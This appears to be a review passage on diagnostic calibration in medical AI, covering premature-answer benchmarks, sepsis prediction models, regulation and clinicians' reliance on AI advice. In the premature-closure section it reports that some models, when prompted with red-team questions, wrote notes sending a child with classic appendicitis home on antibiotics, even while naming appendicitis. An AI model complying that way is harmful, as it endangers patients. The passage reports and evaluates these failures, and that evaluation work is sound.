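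Each case has a sufficiency point, the first finding after which only the correct diagnosis remains possible. In one case, a 56-year-old man has been losing the hearing in his right ear for a year. The first eight findings, which include an old ear operation, a dull eardrum, and thick brown fluid in the middle ear, fit more than one diagnosis. The ninth, a mass of fungal threads seen under the microscope, leaves a fungus ball as the only possible diagnosis. A diagnosis made at the sixth finding counts as premature even if it is correct.

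Three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6) set the sufficiency points, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed exactly. This probably favours cases with one obviously decisive finding. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 cases and, by majority vote, judged 94% accurately annotated. Their own placements of the point typically varied by less than one finding.

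The bigger limitation is the standard for sufficient evidence, which requires ruling out every alternative, however harmful an error or a delay would be. As a result, the sufficiency point comes at finding 21 on average. Doctors treat suspected meningitis long before they have that kind of proof. MedEVM tests whether a model follows an instruction to wait for proof, in a setting where waiting has no penalty.

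### Too early, too late or never

Feng and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table shows five of them, with the percentage of cases in which each model answered before, at or after the sufficiency point, or not at all.

| | Before | At | After | Never | Before, with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
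| Qwen3-235B | 49.7 | 38.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6 | 45.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 94.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6 | 27.0 | 11.0 | 37.4 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | 43.7 | 6.8 | 33.7 | not tested |

Every model answered at the right moment in fewer than half of the cases. Small errors in the sufficiency points don't explain this. When the researchers accepted answers within two findings of the sufficiency point, Qwen3-8B still answered too early in 96.0% of cases.

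Switching on reasoning made all seven models tested this way answer prematurely in 94.1 to 99.7% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 28.5% and Qwen3-14B's from 30.5% to 12.0%. Guessing among the ten candidates would give 10%. Results this close to guessing suggest that the models treated the first few findings as a complete case, which is what most medical exam questions present. The strongest current models, none of which is among the nine tested, would probably not do the same.

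The model may leave cases unanswered because it repeats its earlier actions. Each conversation contains those actions, so by the twentieth finding it may include nineteen consecutive "wait" responses. In a later check on 200 cases, the researchers showed DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence but only its last two actions. The share of cases it never answered fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, which means that much of its apparent caution was a tendency to repeat itself.

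### Reading beliefs from a copied conversation

To find out whether the models lacked the medical knowledge, Feng and colleagues measured which diagnosis each one favoured after every finding. They copied the conversation and added the start of an answer, stopping just before the letter of a diagnosis. They then calculated the model's probability for each of the ten letters and rescaled these to add up to 1. For example, if C has a probability of 0.24 and all ten letters together have 0.60, C's rescaled probability is 0.40. The added text was not part of the real conversation, so the measurement couldn't influence the model's next action.

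At the sufficiency point, the average probability of the correct diagnosis was between 0.70 and 0.86, depending on the model. These averages cover only the cases in which the model hadn't already answered, fewer than ten for Qwen3-8B. The cases with a wrong premature answer are more informative. When the researchers gave the models the evidence up to the sufficiency point, the correct diagnosis had the highest probability in 49 to 78% of these cases. The errors were therefore often due to answering too early rather than to a lack of knowledge.

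The exact probabilities are less trustworthy. The added text presents the model as having decided to answer, even when it would have waited. Because a decision to answer normally implies strong evidence, this may push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Without reasoning, the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was large, at 0.31 to 0.78 over all the findings. With reasoning, the six Qwen models put almost all the probability on a single letter. By then the reasoning has usually settled on a diagnosis, so the probability mostly reflects that choice and is a poor measure of how uncertain the model was beforehand. Changing only which letter stood for which diagnosis altered 9.7 to 28.8% of final outcomes.

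A prediction exercise by Feng and colleagues resembles the earlier test of sufficiency, the property that actions give no information about illness beyond the reported probability. They first predicted whether a diagnosis was wrong from the model's progress through the case and how concentrated its option probabilities were, then added its inclination to answer and recent shifts in its probabilities. The AUROC for all models together rose from 0.845 to 0.879. Qwen3-14B's rose from 0.627 to 0.822, but for three of the newer models it either barely rose or fell slightly.

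### The order of the evidence

A coherent decision-maker should reach the same diagnosis from the same findings, whatever order they came in. Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the sufficiency point and left the rest in place. This changed the final outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model.

That range overstates the effect of order. A model that stops at the fifth finding has seen a different set of five facts in each version, and different facts can reasonably lead to different diagnoses. A fairer comparison uses only pairs in which the model reached the sufficiency point both times. For all models except Qwen3-8B, which had only seven such cases, outcomes differed in 6.2 to 20.6% of these pairs, although the option probabilities at that point were nearly identical. Some of the remaining difference may be general instability, since changing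 the letters alone can have a large effect.

In another test with 318 cases, the researchers inserted a finding that pointed to a wrong diagnosis, in a weak and a strong version. For the man with the fungus ball, it was an ear-pressure test that suggested trapped fluid. When inserted early, the strong version reduced accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points compared with the weak one. The inserted finding does support the wrong diagnosis, so it is reasonable for that diagnosis to receive a higher probability at first. But after all the original evidence had arrived, including the finding that should have ruled out the wrong diagnosis, its probability was still 4.4 to 12.5 percentage points higher than with the weak version.

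### What happens when the model has to wait

Feng and colleagues reran every case that a model had answered prematurely, replacing each attempt to answer before the sufficiency point with "wait". After that point, the model could answer or keep waiting. Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from 32.6% to 62.3% on its 371 premature cases. The gain over the whole benchmark depended on how often a model had answered prematurely, and ranged from 5.3 points for the two Kimi models to 44.9 for Qwen3-8B.

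More evidence was bound to help, but the experiment shows how much accuracy the models lost by stopping early. Their original accuracy on these cases was 10.4 to 47.1%, so they weren't stopping early because they had already worked out the answer. No hospital could use this method directly, because it requires knowing in advance when the evidence will be sufficient.

The researchers therefore designed a procedure that doesn't need the sufficiency point:

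1. A program retrieves notes on how to tell the candidate diseases apart, which a language model has compiled from other case reports.
2. The model reads the notes and all the evidence so far, and either waits or proposes a diagnosis.
3. In a separate conversation, the same model reviews the proposal. It must explain which findings favour this diagnosis over the others, say whether any missing information could change the choice, and copy the supporting passages from the patient's record.
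4. A program checks that the copied passages really appear in the record. The diagnosis goes through only if the review accepts it, finds no important gap, and cites passages that pass this check.

Accuracy rose for all five models tested. The smallest gain was 12.0 points (Qwen3-32B, from 50.9% to 62.9%) and the largest was 51.1 points (Claude Opus 4.8, from 34.2% to 85.3%). Tests on 200 cases show where the gains came from. In the table, "new format" means the procedure's answer format and shorter record of past actions, without the notes or the review.

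| Accuracy (%) | Original set-up | New format only | With review | With notes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5 | 57.5 | 63.0 | 72.0 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.0 | 46.5 | 50.5 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 66.0 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.5 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 86.5 |

Claude's large improvement came mostly from the new format. In the original set-up it never answered 56% of these cases, which reflects the set-up more than its diagnostic ability. Claude also helped set the sufficiency points, so its result is not fully independent of the benchmark. For the other four models, the notes contributed more than the review and did more to prevent premature answers. Qwen3.8-27B answered prematurely in 52.5% of cases with the new format alone, 47.0% with the review and 19.5% with the notes.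 A reviewer that doesn't know which finding separates two diseases can't easily tell when that finding is missing.

The check on copied passages confirms only that they exist, and a real quotation can support a wrong diagnosis. On DiagnosisArena, where each question provides all the evidence at once, every model did better with the notes alone than with the notes and the review. The premature rates without the procedure are also uncertain, since the paper gives 17.0% for Kimi-K2.6 in one analysis and 49.6% in another.

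### When the right response is not to answer

Waiting makes sense only if more evidence is coming. When none is, a model should sometimes say it can't answer, or that the patient needs a doctor. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models on several versions of this problem in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. Premature closure is the medical term for settling on a conclusion before there is enough information.

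In one test, the researchers removed the correct option from half of a set of exam questions and told the models they could abstain. The models chose an option on about 70% of the altered questions. Claude Opus 4.7 did so most often (81% on the MedQA questions) and Gemini 2.5 Pro least often (55%). A prompt that encouraged caution lowered the average to 48%. It also lowered accuracy on the questions that still had a correct option, by only about a point for four of the models and by more for Grok 3. The newer GPT-5.5 did better on similar questions in the MetaMedQA test described earlier, so models may be improving, although the prompts differed.

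In realistic health conversations, the models answered inappropriately 73 to 96% of the time when important information was missing and nothing suggested danger, but only 5 to 36% of the time when information was missing and there were signs of an emergency. Language models graded the answers using criteria that physicians had written. The first range may overstate the problem, because one of the answers counted as inappropriate did not commit to a diagnosis. In that answer, Grok 3 gave a patient with hand tremors a list of possible causes and interim advice, then recommended follow-up care.

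The most worrying failures came from 191 questions that physicians had designed to provoke unsafe answers. One was a request for notes that would send a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes, and in some runs they also named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. A well-calibrated probability would not have helped in those runs, because the models followed the instruction despite having the right diagnosis.

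Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the exam questions but best on the provocative ones, where it failed 59% of the time, compared with 91% for DeepSeek R1. Premature closure therefore doesn't look like one trait that a single score could capture. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) usefully distinguishes overconfidence in a wrong diagnosis from failure to see that asking or abstaining would be better. It recommends pairing answerable cases with versions that lack information, and measuring both the confidence and the decision. MedAbstain, a benchmark by Machcha and colleagues (2026), takes a similar approach. According to Feng and colleagues, it lets models abstain on medical multiple-choice questions with missing or altered context.

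Treatment can begin before the diagnosis is final. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which the model could request tests but immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia. The evaluator considered its plan for the sepsis appropriate, but the model was wrong to stop investigating without ordering the blood count that would have revealed acute leukaemia.

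### Early lists and final diagnoses

A clinician who isn't ready to commit keeps a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Arya Rao, Marc Succi and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages. According to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once they had all the information, but failed to give an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a list can go wrong in more ways than a single answer. But clinicians use the list to decide which tests to order, and a disease missing from it gets no probability.

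Other results from early in a case are more favourable. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI reasoning model proposed diagnoses for real emergency patients at three stages, from triage to admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that 67% of the model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct, compared with 55% of physicians' diagnoses.

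Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented results in October, alongside a paper in *Science*, for Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which diagnoses step by step. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with reference materials and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

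*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. Each case starts with two or three sentences. The system asks questions and orders tests, and a second language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers, inventing plausible results for tests that the file doesn't mention. Within MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding. The others choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, control costs and check for consistency.

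The role that argues against the leading diagnosis is meant to prevent premature closure. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a case of repeated falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the symptoms with earlier stomach surgery and a diet low in fruit, and confirmed scurvy with a vitamin C test.

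But much of the system's accuracy comes from the underlying model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% on its own, with tests and visits costing an estimated $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO with o3 scored 79.9% for $2,397, so its main advantage in that configuration was ordering cheaper tests. The comparison with physicians is also limited because they were generalists working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists or teams, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out.

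These results validate MAI-DxO's diagnoses and its estimated costs, not its probabilities. Nori and colleagues' primary measure is accuracy and their secondary measure is cost, and the results reported from the *Science* paper also concern accuracy and cost. Yet the system depends on its probabilities, because it commits to a diagnosis when its certainty passes a threshold. If that certainty is calibrated and the system always waits for at least 90%, at least 90% of its diagnoses should be right, so an accuracy of 83% would reveal overconfidence. With a threshold of 70%, the same accuracy would not by itself suggest overconfidence. Recording the system's certainty each time it commits, and comparing it with how often the diagnosis is correct, would show whether the system is overconfident.

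## Checks on patient records and systems in hospital use

By the time a case report is published, someone has worked out the diagnosis and chosen which findings to include. Hospital records are less tidy, and most of the patients in them don't have the condition in question. Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, tried to predict which patients sent home from an emergency department would return and need admission within nine days. Only about 1% did, whereas about half of the patients in the simplified heart task were ill.

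Records also have gaps, and a missing result can be a clue because doctors order tests when they suspect something. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) entered −1 for a missing number and a question mark for a missing category. They assumed that a clinician typing into a language model may not use statistical methods to fill gaps.

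Patient records can leave the outcome uncertain. No single test shows whether a patient had sepsis, the organ damage that can follow an infection. Researchers infer it from lab results, drug orders or billing codes, and different rules for doing so identify different patients. Treatment also changes outcomes. If a system warns that a patient will deteriorate and the staff prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

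### Language models and conventional risk models

Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, a statistical method that adds up many small decision trees. GPT-4 was far worse than the trees at ranking patients, and its probabilities were poor. For discharge within 24 hours, the trees had a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-4 had 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every patient a probability of 50%.

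A low Brier score can mislead when the outcome is rare. In predicting transfers to intensive care, GPT-3.5 had a Brier score of 0.06, lower than GPT-4's 0.219, but it ranked patients barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.517). It probably gave nearly every patient a low probability. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) includes a baseline to guard against this, which gives every patient the event's average rate in the training data.

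These GPT models are old, and newer ones do much better. Liu and colleagues had a language model summarise each emergency visit and then predict from the summary and the coded data whether the patient would return. *MedJev* (2026) tested a language model trained to make quick medical decisions, but not on the particular outcome. The table shows AUROCs from these studies.

| Outcome | Language model | Conventional model |
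|---|---|---|
| Discharge within 24 hours (Brown and colleagues) | GPT-4: 0.629 | Boosted trees: 0.847 |
| Transfer to intensive care (Brown and colleagues) | GPT-4: 0.602 | Boosted trees: 0.894 |
| Return and admission, Weill Cornell (Liu and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.746 | Boosted trees: 0.723 |
| Return and admission, Vanderbilt (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-5 mini: 0.789 | Logistic regression: 0.799 |
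| Death in hospital (*MedJev*) | MedJev: 0.926 | Logistic regression on text: 0.879 |

The Vanderbilt comparison is weak evidence because only 106 of the 10,000 sampled visits led to a return admission. At Weill Cornell, the language model did slightly better but was less reliable, as about 24% of Gemini's summaries contained at least one clinical fact that the record didn't support.

Other recent papers disagree about whether language models or locally trained models are better. *ClinicRealm* disputes the common view that language models generally do worse, while *GLoC-EHR* (2026) found that language models without task-specific training did far worse than every trained model. The difference probably depends partly on how much local data the conventional model had. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), a language model matched classifiers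 at predicting death from cancer, but those classifiers were trained on only 264 to 1,733 records per cancer. Results also depend on the outcome being predicted. MedJev did better than a conventional model at predicting deaths, but worse than one at predicting stays of more than seven days (by 0.045) and admission from the emergency department (by 0.064). Admissions and lengths of stay depend partly on how a hospital is run, and a general model has no information about that.

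The cancer study also trained a probe on the language model's internal activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.868, only 0.011 higher than that of the model's own answers, so the answers already contained most of the information about risk that a simple probe could extract.

Adding examples to the prompt is a common way to give a language model local knowledge. It raised Gemini's AUROC at Weill Cornell from 0.703 to 0.746 but didn't consistently help at Vanderbilt. In the cancer study, prompts with similar patients did worse than the trained classifiers. Liu and colleagues chose equal numbers of patients who did and didn't return as examples, which might lead a model to overestimate the probability of a return, and the AUROC wouldn't show this error.

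### Calibration on records

There is much less evidence about calibration. According to *CURA* (2026), the vast majority of studies that predict risk with clinical language models focus on discrimination. Liu and colleagues judged whether their system was fit for deployment by its discrimination, data requirements, cost and invented facts, but not by its calibration or net benefit.

*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) checked the calibration of frontier models' survival estimates for cancer patients. It compared the estimates with those of random survival forests, a version of the random forest for survival times, and the forests generally did better. The study also used a test called D-calibration. If the predicted survival curves are right, a tenth of patients should die while their curve is between 100% and 90%, another tenth while it is between 90% and 80%,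 and so on. The test rejected good calibration for most combinations of model, cancer and patient group. In a large sample it can reject a model over a small error, but the study describes calibration as frequently poor.

Training on hospital records seems to help calibration. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* reports that Lang1, a language model trained on such records and fine-tuned for each task, was well calibrated on all five of its tasks. With a billion parameters, it also outperformed much larger general models.

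Another obstacle is that models tend to write round numbers. On intensive-care records, *TRIAGE* found that seven values made up 75.3% of the probabilities that gpt-oss-120b wrote without reasoning, and 86.5% of Qwen3-14B's. For an outcome that affects 1% of patients, the useful decision thresholds may all lie below 10%, where a model that writes only a few round numbers can make few distinctions between patients.

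### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented risk model in hospital use is a sepsis model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals. The model, which is not a language model, calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

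Independent validations found much worse results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled results from 11 sites and got an AUROC of 0.65. The best-known of these validations, published in 2021, covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 and poor calibration. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have improved.

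Epic's figures differed from Michigan's partly because the two defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

The model's measured performance depended even more on when the scores were taken. A later Michigan study, summarised in 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, found an AUROC of 0.87 when it included scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUROC fell to 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, with only those from before the first signs of treatment. The model used antibiotic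 orders as a predictor, so some of its apparent predictive ability came from doctors who already suspected sepsis.

Results also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common. Patel and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at two where fewer than 5% did. A difference in prevalence alone wouldn't change the AUROC, so the patients must have differed in other ways too, and correcting the scores for prevalence wouldn't have been enough.

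Epic responded to a different critical study by saying that each hospital chooses its own threshold and that a lower one gives more timely alerts, according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. That is true, but a lower threshold also produces more false alarms and does not improve the model's ranking of patients.

### The revised version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, based on boosted trees that each hospital can tune to its own data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. It outperformed the first version in all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version.

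| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 6 | 26 | 14 | 6 |

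The last row isn't in the paper but is calculated from its figures, counting each patient once and treating a false alarm as one-ninth as bad as a missed case. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC but one of the lowest net benefits, because so few of its patients have sepsis. A hospital unwilling to accept about seven false alarms for each true one would get no benefit at Michigan's threshold.

The figures also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour without a blood count, because the model isn't reliable for them. At Michigan, they made up 30.1% of sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all sepsis cases.

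*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's measured performance depends on what counts as a prediction. The study covered 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts system near Boston and used the version of the model without local tuning. When it used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. When it instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts per true one. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences, while the patient-level figures are more relevant to a hospital deciding whom to put on a watchlist.

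Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts. In the Tufts data, silencing them for eight hours lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53, because an early alert could suppress a later one closer to the onset of sepsis. This drop may overstate the harm, since the early alert would already have drawn attention to the right patient.

None of this evidence shows that the score can be read as a probability. Tuttle and colleagues state that it is not an absolute probability, and only 14.5% of Tufts patients who reached a score of 25 had sepsis. Wong and colleagues put their calibration plots in a supplement and give no calibration figures in the article. Patel and colleagues collected the AUROC and measures of alert accuracy but not calibration. Eight years after the model's release, researchers have published far more evidence on how well it ranks patients than on how likely sepsis is at a given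 score.

### Monitoring a system in use

A hospital still needs to monitor a system after validating it. As patients, tests and treatments change, calibration can drift, so that the same reported probability gradually corresponds to a different frequency of disease. The AUROC may not change when this happens, so the hospital should regularly compare the observed and expected numbers of cases and redraw the calibration plot. For a language model, it should also do this whenever the supplier changes the model or someone edits the prompt.

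The number of alerts is the quickest thing to check because it doesn't require data on patient outcomes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mix of patients changed abruptly. But a rise in alerts could mean more sepsis or a worse model, and hospitals need outcome data to tell which.

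How quickly outcomes accumulate depends on the group. Tufts recorded 1,049 sepsis cases in 77 days, a rate that would produce the 100 cases early recommendations set as a minimum for validation in about a week. Only 54 of those cases were in patients under 34, so the same check in that group would take nearly five months. Subgroup checks can still reveal large differences. At a threshold of 25, the Tufts model flagged 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 and 35% in those under 34. It also flagged about a third of the older patients who didn't have sepsis, but fewer than 1% of the younger ones. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed the rate of sepsis, but they compared AUROCs and typical scores, which wouldn't show this kind of difference at a fixed threshold.

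If the probabilities have drifted, the hospital can recalibrate them, or retrain the model if it has also become worse at ranking patients by risk. Both are risky once clinicians act on the predictions. Suppose a system predicts a 40% risk of deterioration for each of 100 patients, and the hospital treats everyone above 30%. Treatment halves the risk, so 20 patients deteriorate. In the monitoring data, the system appears to overestimate risk, and recalibration lowers its 40% to 20%. The next 100 such patients fall below the threshold and get no treatment, and 40 of them deteriorate.

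With sepsis, the bias can instead make an alert look correct, because the usual research definition requires orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to place those orders can help make the patient a recorded case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived and that the hospitals already had alerts from the old one, so the effect was probably small.

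The cleanest solution is to run the system silently, recording its output without showing it to anyone, as Tufts did. Tufts found an AUROC of 0.86 per patient, within the range from the four systems with live alerts. This is mildly reassuring, although Tufts used the untuned version. Silent running is harder to justify once staff depend on the alerts, which is why Wong and colleagues say they couldn't do it. A hospital could instead withhold a random share of alerts, if the evidence that they help is weak enough to make that ethical. It could also model what would have happened without treatment, but that requires good data on who got treated and why.

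### What guidelines and regulators ask for

TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, recommends that researchers report how they measured discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness. TRIPOD-LLM adapts these recommendations to language models, and PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge whether a study's methods are likely to have biased its results. None of the three sets a level of calibration that a system must reach. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI but reported calibration only in the supplement.

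In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which decision-support software counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, classifies software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device, because it supports an urgent decision that leaves little time for review. Software that advises patients rather than professionals is also a device. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules for some software, such as a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The rules would apply if the same program predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

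FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains that the 2022 version of the FDA guidance treated any risk probability or score for a specific disease as a diagnostic output, which would have made the software a device. The new version is looser because it drops that statement.

Software stays outside the device rules only if it lets professionals review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA recommends describing the data and validation results, pointing out groups in which performance is untested or highly variable, and telling the user about missing inputs. These recommendations cover some kinds of uncertainty but don't mention calibration. A separate FDA draft guidance from January 2025 covers what developers should submit for AI-enabled devices that need review.

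Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to state the relevant accuracy metrics in their instructions, but it doesn't mention calibration. These requirements don't apply yet. An amending regulation delayed them, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The second group includes medical devices, and its deadline was postponed by 12 months, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*.

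TRIPOD+AI, the FDA's decision-support guidance and Article 15 do not call for checking whether a system's recommendations contain information that its reported probabilities lack. This omission matters little for conventional risk models. An alert that fires whenever a score reaches a fixed threshold can't contain information that the score lacks, so sufficiency holds automatically. Sufficiency isn't guaranteed when a language model writes a probability and a recommendation separately. A hospital could test such a model during a silent period, before its advice can affect outcomes, by storing both outputs for every patient and adding the outcomes later.

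## Trials with clinicians and patients who use the AI's advice

An AI system can pass every check on its probabilities and still not improve anyone's decisions. The system may turn an accurate probability into a poor recommendation, or the person using it may give the wrong weight to what it shows.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on X-rays, with help from a tool that estimated how likely each one was. The researchers turned these estimates into yes-or-no predictions with a cut-off of 0.6, which came from tuning the tool for accuracy. If the estimates were calibrated risks, this cut-off would treat a false alarm as 1.5 times as bad as a missed finding, which few doctors would choose. The conversion also loses information, because a reader who sees only "absent" can't tell a 5% chance from a 55% chance.

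### How radiologists weigh an AI's probability

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how radiologists perform when they see an AI's probability. Their dataset, described in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), contains the probabilities that 227 radiologists gave for 324 past chest X-rays, with and without the AI's probability and the patient's history. On average, the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight and ignoring the overlap between its evidence and their own.

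To see why the overlap matters, let $h$ be the radiologist's probability, $a$ the AI's and $\pi$ the prevalence. If the two judgements are independent once we know whether the patient is ill, Bayes' rule combines them as

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{h}{1-h}\times\frac{a}{1-a}\bigg/\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If the prevalence is 10% and a radiologist and an AI each estimate 30% from independent evidence, the combined probability is 62%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on the lung, the AI's estimate adds nothing and the probability is still 30%. A radiologist who wrongly treats the estimates as independent, but gives the AI's evidence half the weight that independent evidence would deserve, ends up at 46%. The two errors partly cancel out, so correcting only the underweighting would move the radiologist from 46% to 62%, further from the correct 30%.

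Expressing AI advice as a number doesn't seem to be the main reason people give it too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* tested advice in words instead of probabilities and also found that people underweighted it. Its estimates suggest that people rely more on an AI they believe to be accurate, which is sensible if the belief is right.

### Rejecting good advice

Dermatologists were even more reluctant to follow the AI's advice in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept it in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

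The second figure looks like good judgement, but it mostly reflects a habit of not changing answers. These dermatologists gave up a right answer in 14% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and corrected a wrong one in 10% of the cases where it was right. The advice therefore fixed 139 answers and spoiled 82, a net gain of 57. Always following the AI in these 1,953 cases would have produced a net gain of 815. (The study reports that participants followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice, but that comparison probably includes cases where they already agreed with the AI.)

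Other trials have found smaller losses of the same kind. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, endoscopists looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial of physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine, found that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model scored higher on its own.

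Clinicians can become less reluctant to accept an AI's advice as they use it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged at first and 12% by the second year, although some individuals still rejected half and others almost none.

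This wasn't a randomised trial, and radiologists can agree with the tool when it is wrong. They may have learned that the tool was reliable, or they may have started checking it less carefully. After radiologists diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged, the radiologist and the tool agreed that there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses were probably mistakes, but clots can also dissolve with treatment.

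### Accepting bad advice

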